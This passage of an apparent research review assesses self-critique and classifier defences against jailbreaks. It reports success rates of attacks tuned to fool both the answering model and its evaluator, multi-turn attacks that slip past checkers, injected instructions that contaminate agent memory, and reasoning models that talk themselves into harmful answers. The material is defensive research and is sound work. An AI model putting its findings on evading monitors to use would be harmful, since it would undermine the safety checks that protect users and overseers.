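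Using another company's model as the critic gives less independence than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On a larger leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to this agreement, and sharing an architecture added about 8. The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even across developers, so the problem may grow as models improve.

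*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of automated judge. A much stronger critic seems to help, however. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), judges compared revisions made with and without a user's feedback. For revisions by the small model Qwen3-8B, a much larger judge preferred the version with feedback 80.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% when Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions. For revisions by the stronger Gemini-3-Flash, the larger judge did no better than the model judging itself, with both near 54%. None of these studies tested jailbreaks.

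### A model that judges its own prompt or answer

Brown and colleagues tested a self-judging defence against attacks on the writer alone and on both the writer and the critic. Their critic, which they call the evaluator, reads the prompt, the answer or both, and replies only "safe" or "unsafe". The system refuses if the reply is "unsafe" and never rewrites an answer, so the final ASR is s × m.

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and attached strings that GCG had tuned against the writer. Without a defence, the ASR under the keyword rule was 95% for Vicuna-7B, 89% for Mistral-7B and 45% for Llama 2. They then built several attacks that also targeted the evaluator. The table shows results for Vicuna and Llama 2, each acting as its own evaluator, under the most successful combined attack in the main results for each setting.

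| Model | Evaluator reads | ASR, no defence | Final ASR, attack on writer only | Unsafe answers, attack on both | Final ASR, attack on both | Missed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Prompt | 95% | 0% | 61% | 59% | 0.97 |
| Vicuna | Answer | 95% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | Both | 95% | 3% | 57% | 49% | 0.86 |
| Llama 2 | Prompt | 45% | 0% | 27% | 27% | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 | Answer | 45% | 1% | 23% | 21% | 0.91 |
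| Llama 2 | Both | 45% | 2% | 63% | 37% | 0.59 |

Self-evaluation looks almost perfect against attacks on the writer alone. When the attack also targeted the evaluator, Vicuna missed all of its own unsafe answers if it read only the answer. The attack success rate was then 67% instead of 95%, but only because the combined attack got unsafe answers from the writer less often.

The near-zero results are also less impressive than they look, because every evaluator in the study flagged at least 68% of harmless requests when the optimised string was attached. The evaluators may therefore have reacted to the strange text as much as to the harm, and a readable jailbreak would not contain such text. Brown and colleagues tested only attacks that use strange text, and only in English.

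### The case that the defence still helps

Brown and colleagues argue that self-evaluation is worth having even under attack. In their tests, attacking both models never gave a higher ASR than attacking the undefended writer. They add that a string which makes a model write something harmful does not stop the same model from recognising the harm, so an attacker also has to find a way to prevent that recognition. They acknowledge that their combined attacks are only a baseline and that stronger ones are possible.

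The argument is reasonably strong for Vicuna, since 67% is clearly below 95%, but weak for Llama 2. In an appendix, three more versions of the combined attack on Llama 2 gave final ASRs of 20%, 35% and 44%, the last only one percentage point below the undefended rate of 45%. The last version made Llama 2 write unsafe answers to 66% of the requests before the evaluator checked them, so 45% was not the most an attacker could achieve against the undefended model. It is fairer to compare 66% with 44%, which means the evaluator stopped a third of the unsafe answers.

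The researchers also claim that adaptive attacks weaken self-evaluation less than they weaken existing checkers. Their figures for evaluators that read only the answer don't support this. Under adaptive attack, the final ASR rose from 0% to 67% with Vicuna as the evaluator, but fell from 86% to 67% with OpenAI's moderation service. The service's rate was already so high that it had little room to rise.

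### Llama Guard 2 and the moderation services

Brown and colleagues compared self-evaluation with Llama Guard 2 and with moderation services from OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and Perspective. Their published scores imply that Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 each recognised all 100 prompts containing strings tuned against Vicuna. GPT-4 recognised 99, Llama Guard 2 recognised 92 and Perspective 83, but OpenAI's service recognised only 7 and Azure 3.

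The two worst results have different causes. Azure had flagged 72 of the same requests without the strings, so the attack did mislead it. OpenAI's service had flagged only 10, so it was already poor at recognising these requests.

The next table shows one combined attack, with Vicuna as the writer and each checker reading both the prompt and the answer.

| Checker | Unsafe answers written | Unsafe answers passed | Missed (m) |
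|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 72% | 12% | 0.17 |
| Perspective | 57% | 47% | 0.82 |
| Vicuna itself | 57% | 49% | 0.86 |
| Azure | 57% | 57% | 1.00 |
| OpenAI | 57% | 57% | 1.00 |

Llama Guard 2 did much better here than Vicuna judging itself. In a different attack that reached the checker through the answer, Llama Guard 2 let through 28% and Vicuna 21%. The identical 57% in five rows suggests that the researchers reused the attack they had tuned against Vicuna. If so, GPT-4's result shows only that an attack tuned to a small open model didn't transfer to it.

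Brown and colleagues also report that Llama Guard 2 let through 83% of attacks that targeted only the writer, and suggest that its safety training made it more fragile than the base Llama 3. The 83% figure is probably a mistake, because the same paper gives Llama Guard 2 an F1 score of 83.6 in that setting. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct, so a checker that let through 83 of 95 harmful answers could not score much above 30.

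By contrast, other work suggests that specialised training helps. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that even the simplest change to an answer could sway a general-purpose judge, but typically had little effect on models trained specifically to judge safety. Such training does not guarantee protection, however. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a test of 15 attack techniques in which optimised attacks could make judges pass 100% of harmful outputs.

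### What the critic should read

Hiding the prompt from the critic did not reliably help in Brown and colleagues' tests, although Phute and colleagues, Kim and Cho, and Pisano and colleagues all hid it in at least part of their defences. When the attack reached the critic through the answer, Vicuna, acting as the critic, missed all the unsafe answers if it saw only those answers, but 26% if it also saw the prompt. However, showing the prompt let attackers address the critic directly, and Vicuna then missed up to 86%.

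A critic without the prompt can also lack information it needs. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a system revised its output on the advice of a judge that had not seen the material the output was supposed to be consistent with. The revised output was worse than the original on two of three collections of texts. The study concerns ordinary errors, but an answer in coded language poses the same difficulty, because it may look innocent to a critic that hasn't seen the question.

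Anthropic found this weakness in its own classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got Claude to disguise harmful answers so that a classifier reading only the answer passed them. Anthropic replaced that classifier with one that reads each answer together with its prompt. Attacks of this general type can also leave the attacker with worse answers. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%.

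### Searches that adapt to the checker

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, tested several checkers against automated attacks that used feedback from both the writer and the checker. Their own method, SelfGrader, has a model grade the prompt from 0 to 100, once for how malicious it is and once for how benign. The software doesn't wait for a written verdict. It reads the probability that the model gives to each number and calculates the average grade. If M is the average for malice and B the average for benignness, the danger score is

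½ × [M + (100 − B)]

and the software blocks prompts that score above 50. With M at 70 and B at 20, for example, the score is 75. The researchers expect this to be harder to manipulate than a single word, because an attacker has to shift two opposite grades at once.

The table gives the ASR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct under three adaptive attacks. TAP and LLM-Fuzzer search for a single prompt that works, while X-Teaming spreads the attack over a conversation.

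| Checker | TAP | LLM-Fuzzer | X-Teaming | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 49% | 91% | 51.3% |
| Llama Guard, reading the answer | 14% | 35% | 85% | 44.7% |
| GuardReasoner, reading the answer | 5% | 3% | 76% | 28.0% |
| GuardReasoner, reading the prompt | 3% | 0% | 64% | 22.3% |
| SelfDefend, summarising the user's intent | 6% | 3% | 22% | 10.3% |
| SelfGrader | 6% | 2% | 0% | 2.7% |

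GuardReasoner is the closest of these to a written critique, because it reasons in several steps before giving a verdict. It stopped nearly all the LLM-Fuzzer attacks, but five in six of the successful X-Teaming attacks still got past it when it read the answers. Writing out its reasoning evidently did not protect it from an attack spread over several turns.

SelfGrader's own figures apply only loosely to self-critique, because it judges the prompt before the model answers and produces no critique or rewrite. The figures also depend on which model does the grading. With grades from 0 to 9 and six non-adaptive attacks, SelfGrader let through 6% of attack prompts when Llama 3 graded them and 18.5% when the older Vicuna-13B did.

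The researchers also tried a search aimed specifically at each checker's verdict. SelfGrader let none of the resulting prompts through, but this is weak evidence that it can resist such attacks, because the search made prompts less effective even against Llama Guard, which let through 56% of the original prompts and only 47% after the search. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that the long instructions surrounding the prompt dilute the added text.

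The adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* broke or substantially weakened 12 published defences, none of which was a critique-and-regenerate loop.

### Self-evaluation on newer models

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their *SoK* comparison, ran nine jailbreak methods against a self-evaluation defence on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 50 harmful requests per method. It cut the average ASR from 34% to 18%. The results varied a great deal by attack:

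| Attack | No defence | Self-evaluation | Residual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 40% | 0% | 0.00 |
| CodeChameleon | 62% | 22% | 0.35 |
| PAIR | 22% | 10% | 0.45 |
| AutoDAN | 76% | 44% | 0.58 |
| DeepInception | 42% | 26% | 0.62 |
| Jailbroken | 22% | 20% | 0.91 |
| TAP | 40% | 38% | 0.95 |

GCG never succeeded against this model, even without a defence, and In-Context Attack succeeded with only one request. In earlier work, self-evaluation had stopped GCG and, on some models, AutoDAN most convincingly, but here AutoDAN still worked 44% of the time. Self-Reminder did better overall, at 6.4%.

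The same researchers tested AI agents, which make plans and use tools before they reply. Self-evaluation brought the share of harmful final replies to zero under three attacks, but a critic that reads only the final reply cannot undo what the agent has already done. Under one of these attacks, 94% of the agent's plans were still unsafe, compared with 26% with neither an attack nor a defence. Under another, 96% of what the agent had stored in memory was unsafe.

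Mia and colleagues tested self-evaluation on a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-4B, but only with plain harmful questions. The attack success rate was already just 3.7% without self-evaluation, so there was little to defend against, and it fell to 1.6% with it. No one seems to have published a test of the full critique and regeneration loop on a current reasoning model with attacks tuned to the critic.

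*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes reasoning models that identify a request as harmful and then generate reasons to answer it. A reasoning critic could presumably justify a harmful answer in the same way. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested two trained defences on five reasoning models. When the attack adapted, one defence kept nearly all its protection on most of the models, but the other lost much of its protection. Even for reasoning models, then, results against static attacks are not a safe guide to how a defence will perform against adaptive ones.

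### Trained classifiers as the alternative

Anthropic's account is the most detailed evidence on what a company can do with a defence that requires training. Cunningham and colleagues trained separate classifiers to detect requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then paid people to look for jailbreaks that would work on most of eight target questions. This was a far more demanding test than a fixed set of prompts, because the attackers could see what failed and try again.

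In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The compute figures are relative to the first system.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Live traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
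| One classifier reading both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Internal probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about four vulnerabilities, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. None of the paid testers found an attack that got either of the last two systems to answer all eight questions in comparable detail. Experts outside the paid programme did so against the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

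The final design also deals with shared mistakes. Its first stage is a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of the writer's internal activations. The probe adds almost no computation because the writer has already produced those activations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone. A second source of evidence may therefore help defenders more than a second model reading the same text.

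Anthropic's final system also refuses far fewer ordinary requests than Self-Exam does. It flagged 0.05% of live traffic, whereas Self-Exam increased refusals of ordinary queries by an average of 2.3 percentage points in tests on six open models, a figure about 46 times as large. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic's classifiers screen only for weapons of mass destruction, while a self-critique instruction usually covers every kind of harm. Three of Brown and colleagues' evaluators flagged none of 100 harmless requests, but that is too few requests to demonstrate a rate as low as 0.05%.

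Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI also uses two stages, in which a fast classifier detects sensitive topics and a slower one examines the flagged conversations. Neither company appears to have published a comparison of its classifiers with a self-critique loop under the same attacks. Brown and colleagues' test of Llama Guard 2 comes closest, but it used a much older classifier and a critic that could only refuse.

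## When the fault is detected and the new answer still fails

Attacks on the critic raise m, the share of unsafe answers that the critique misses. A loop can also fail after a correct critique if the new answer is still unsafe. Kim and Cho traced most of their failures to the rewriting step, but their models dated from 2023. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 separate finding a fault from repairing it in newer models. None used a standard jailbreak, so applying their results to jailbreaks takes some guesswork.

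### Right reasoning, wrong answer

With a reasoning model, researchers can compare the written reasoning with the final answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, did this while pressing models to abandon correct answers. They asked a question and then pushed back eight times, repeating the question each time. Some of their messages expressed doubt or annoyance, some claimed that experts or most people disagreed, and two suggested a particular wrong answer, but none offered new evidence. The questions were harmless, and the researchers state that their prompts are not jailbreaks.

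The study used 700 questions from each of three sets: MT-Consistency (general knowledge, with four options), MMLU-Pro (harder questions, mostly with ten options) and GSM8K (school mathematics). A judge model extracted the chosen option from the reasoning alone. In one case, the user asked "Are you sure?" and Qwen3-32B's reasoning again concluded that the answer was C, but its reply gave D.

On MT-Consistency, Qwen3-32B gave up a correct answer on 67 questions with reasoning switched on and 179 with it switched off, so reasoning made the model much harder to sway. But in about 34 of the 67 cases, its reasoning still supported the correct answer when the model gave it up. With reasoning off, the change of answer contradicted the preceding text in only about 23 of the 179 cases.

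The judge seems to have read the reasoning accurately. GPT-4o reread 100 cases in which the reasoning was right and the answer wrong. It extracted the same option in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed in one. The researchers also found that the option letter Qwen was most likely to write immediately after its reasoning was correct in 84% of the cases they tested. Qwen would usually have answered correctly if it had been limited to a single letter at that point, so the error arose while it was writing the full reply.

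### Why the repair did more harm than good

Li and colleagues tried the obvious repair, which is to regenerate any answer that disagrees with the reasoning and tell the model to match the option that the reasoning reached. The two middle columns give shares of the regenerated answers.

| Question set | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | 13% | 56% | −2.6 points |
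| MMLU-Pro | 19% | 35% | −1.7 points |
| GSM8K | not given | 0% | +0.1 points |

The repair also made the model change its answers more often, by 11.2 points on MT-Consistency and 9.3 on MMLU-Pro. It hardly affected GSM8K, where the answer is the last step of the calculation, so it rarely contradicts the reasoning.

Li and colleagues argue that the model's reasoning is useful for detecting a fault but unreliable as a basis for correcting it. After several rounds of pressure, the reasoning discusses both the user's wrong option and the right one, so a new answer written to match it adopts the wrong option about as often as the right one.

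That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. A repair can't spoil an answer that contradicts correct reasoning, because that answer is already wrong, so the spoiled answers must be ones that would otherwise have been right. In some cases, the reasoning may have wrongly shifted to the user's position while the answer stayed correct, and the repair then changed the answer to match the faulty reasoning. GPT-4o's check did not include cases of that kind. Other answers may have been spoiled because an earlier repair changed the rest of the conversation. The researchers don't separate these causes. Their detector could reliably identify when the reasoning and the answer disagreed, but it could not determine which was right.

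Correcting a detected fault is easier in a jailbreak defence in two respects. If a critic correctly labels an answer harmful, that label identifies the text to replace. The software can also return a stock refusal when the rewrite may still be harmful, whereas a quiz question has no safe default answer.

The risk from contaminated text does carry over to Kim and Cho's loop and to CaC-self. In both, the jailbreak stays in the context during the rewrite, and even a critique that correctly describes the harm may repeat some of the attacker's words. Li and colleagues found no repair that worked, and they suggest intervening while the model writes its answer instead of rewriting it afterwards. Their evidence comes mostly from the Qwen3 family, because the other models they tested changed too few answers to support firm conclusions.

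### Errors that models miss in their own text

A model may also fail to notice an error because the error appears in its own writing. *Self-Correction Bench* measures this by putting the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the experimenter starts the model's reply with the wrong answer and lets the model continue. The mistakes range from "1 + 1 = 3" to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions, so this is not a jailbreak test either.

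The size of the gap, which the paper calls the blind spot, is

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

On the simplest questions, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the user had made the mistake and 42.7% of the time when the mistake was in its own reply. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%. Over all three sets of questions, the average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning was 64.5%.

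Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, which would bring the average down to about 7%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections cut its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with. The paper attributes the difference to training data, because the typical example in ordinary fine-tuning sets contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens.

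The 64.5% does not estimate how often a critic would miss harm, because the model was not told to check anything and was continuing a reply that already contained the error. The experimenters had also planted the errors, choosing ones that the models could mostly correct in a user's message. When they presented mistakes that three small models had made on their own as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. In most of those cases, the model may not have known the right answer.

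Jailbreaks may be more like the planted errors. Ding and colleagues showed that models often recognise a harmful request but answer it anyway, so the failure is usually not due to a lack of knowledge.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a test closer to the critique step, because they always told the model to check. They planted a wrong claim in the model's thinking on mathematics and logic problems. In some versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. In ten of 12 settings, the most effective of these labels produced a statistically significant increase, of 23 to 93 percentage points, in how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. On one set of logic puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own thinking, but rejected it 93% of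 the time when it also appeared as a user message. Each setting had only 30 cases.

Part of the gain came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text. On Qwen2.5-72B, putting brackets or similar marks around the claim helped on its own, and labelling the claim as another author's increased the effect.

Explicit rejection did not lead to more correct final answers, though. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, so the new label mainly made them report errors they could already correct. This would help a loop at the gate, which needs an explicit verdict, but the rewrite might be no better.

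### Who should appear to have written the first answer

These results suggest presenting the first answer to the critic as someone else's work. Bergeron's correction step already does this. Gallego's loop does not, which may be one reason it did so badly on Mistral. *Self-Correction Bench* suggests passing the output to another agent, which turns the model's own errors into external ones.

It seems safer to show the model the jailbroken answer as a quoted document by an unnamed author, in a new conversation that leaves out the jailbreak. Attributing the answer to the user worked on logic puzzles, but it is probably a mistake here because developers train models to follow users' instructions, and a jailbroken answer can contain instructions. Chen and colleagues found that models adopted a wrong claim from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time by default, but that a single instruction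 to trust the claim removed this resistance. A jailbreak still in the context could supply that instruction.

No published jailbreak test seems to have changed only the apparent author of the answer. Such a test would be easy to run, since the same saved answers and critique instruction could be used with every author label. Researchers should report the critic's misses and the failed rewrites separately, because Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a new label could reduce the misses without improving the rewrites.

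### Asking for the check before the answer

Some defences ask the model to check its answer before writing it. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) tested an instruction that told the model to verify, before responding, that its answer did not adopt any injected preference or instruction. The paper addresses a different problem from jailbreaking. It studies injected material that stays in an AI agent's software and affects later work, such as a false fact or a rule always to recommend Python. An answer counts as contaminated if it reflects that material.

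| Model | Contaminated, no defence | Contaminated, with the instruction | Runs per figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 75% | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% | 80% | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 80% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 55% | 20 |

Wang calls the instruction actively harmful on Claude Sonnet 4 and suggests that it gave the model another chance to reaffirm the injected content. But the rise from 70% to 80% is a difference of only two runs, from 14 to 16 out of 20, which could easily be chance. The improvement on Gemini, from 20 contaminated runs to 11, is more convincing.

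Even the larger samples are less informative than they look, because each figure covers only four scenarios, run with small variations and no sampling randomness. For GPT-4o-mini, six of the seven defence conditions gave exactly 25%, 50% or 75%. This suggests that all runs of a given scenario succeeded or failed together, in which case 100 runs provide little more evidence than four.

This test also provides little evidence about criticising a finished answer. The model had no first answer to examine, and it received the instruction alongside the injected material, so the method resembles Self-Reminder more than a critique.

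Wang tested a check after the answer, in a separate call that left out the contaminated context. It cut contamination by 20% to 79% across eight models, with a median of 36.5%. GPT-4o-mini is the only model in both experiments. The instruction beforehand had no effect on it, while the separate check halved its contamination from 50% to 25%, but there were only four scenarios, so that could be a change in one. Wang credits the clean context, but the timing of the check also differed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A stronger defence, which could compare answers with trusted reference outputs, left contamination at 10% or less on seven of the eight models.

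The separate check worked better on false facts than on preferences. A model can reject a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Lyon because the claim contradicts what it has learned, but a rule to recommend Python doesn't contradict any learned fact. Bomb-making instructions are more like the false fact, since a critic can recognise the problem from the text alone, whereas a critic might need something to compare a slanted answer with, as it would for a preference.

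### Rewriting slanted summaries

In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026) gave the model such a comparison. They had five small open models summarise transcripts of 100 videos of US congressional proceedings in about 100 words each. The attack prompt ordered the model to ignore its safeguards and favour one political side. It is built like a jailbreak but differs from a standard one because developers have not specifically trained most models to refuse political slant. The models refused only about 7% of 1,200 such prompts.

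The defence is a direct version of the loop:

1. The model writes a summary under the attack.
2. It takes the role of an auditor and lists any loaded language, partisan framing or flattery of the user's views.
3. It rewrites the summary, using the audit, the slanted draft and the original transcript.

The loop has no gate, so every draft goes through all three steps. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, scored the summaries for neutrality from 1 (extremely biased) to 5 (unbiased).

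| Model | Neutral request, no attack | Draft under attack | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.66 | 2.65 | 4.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.60 | 1.14 | 4.34 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.64 | 3.95 | 4.57 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 3.85 | 1.00 | 4.46 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.47 | 3.59 | 4.44 |
| Mean | 4.24 | 2.47 | 4.49 |

The rewrites scored almost the same however bad the drafts were. In the most striking case, every Ministral draft got the worst possible score of 1, yet the rewrites averaged 4.46. Phi's results are little evidence about defence, because its drafts under attack scored higher than its summaries without an attack.

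Panchagnula and colleagues report a rise from 2.14 to 4.56, but those figures come from different conditions. They give 2.14 as the average for a milder biased prompt, although the five scores in their table average 1.72. The 4.56 comes from a version of the loop with extra guidance in the first prompt. The like-for-like change for the plain loop is from 2.47 to 4.49.

That extra guidance helps in judging Huang and colleagues' objection about better first prompts. The model was instructed to identify the policy under debate, set out the arguments on both sides and remove the requested slant. Against the milder attack, guidance of this kind raised the mean score from 1.72 to 4.16 in a single pass, nearly as high as for a neutral request. Against the stronger attack, it raised the drafts only from 2.47 to 3.47, and the rewrite then brought them to 4.56. With a good first prompt, the loop therefore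 added little against the milder attack but a good deal against the stronger one.

The averages don't show how many summaries stayed slanted. Gemma's 4.34 could mean that nearly all its rewrites were slightly imperfect, or that about one in six still got the worst score and the rest were perfect. Only one model judged the results, with no human raters. The rewriting step also targeted the same qualities the judge rewarded, which may be why Phi and Ministral scored higher after the rewrite than on a neutral request.

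### Whether a source text makes repair easier

A transcript should help with this kind of repair. A model that sees only the slanted draft can remove loaded words but can't restore arguments the draft left out. The transcript contains those arguments, and the attacker didn't write it. In Li and colleagues' repair, by contrast, the model had to work from reasoning that already contained the user's wrong suggestion.

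Evidence from ordinary tasks also suggests that repair works better when the model has something to check its answer against. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five recent models revise their own answers with no outside feedback and no attack. The gains were largest on SAT problems, which ask for true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. A solution is hard to find but easy to check against the formula. Revision removed an average of 66% of the errors, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the SAT problems.

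That figure reached 13.25% on sets of harder reasoning and knowledge questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% on SAT. On one multiple-choice reasoning set, it corrected 12.75% of the answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly.

The comparison between sets is imperfect, because the models revised their SAT answers directly but wrote a critique first on the reasoning and knowledge questions. But within one collection of reasoning tasks that all used the same procedure, the tasks that were easier to check also tended to gain more (a correlation of 0.65). Stav and colleagues did not test summaries.

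This does not prove that the transcript made the political rewrites work, because Panchagnula and colleagues ran no version without it. They also do not list the attack prompt among the inputs to the last step. If their software left that prompt out, the rewrites may have succeeded because the attacker's instructions were gone, as in Bergeron's correction step.

Running the last step in all four combinations, with or without the transcript and with or without the attack prompt, would settle this. If removing the attack matters most, the result should extend to many other jailbreaks. If the transcript matters most, the benefit would be limited to tasks such as summarising, translating or answering questions about a document, and only where the attacker can't alter the document. It wouldn't extend to a request for a weapon recipe, which comes with no trustworthy source and which the model can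 refuse without one.
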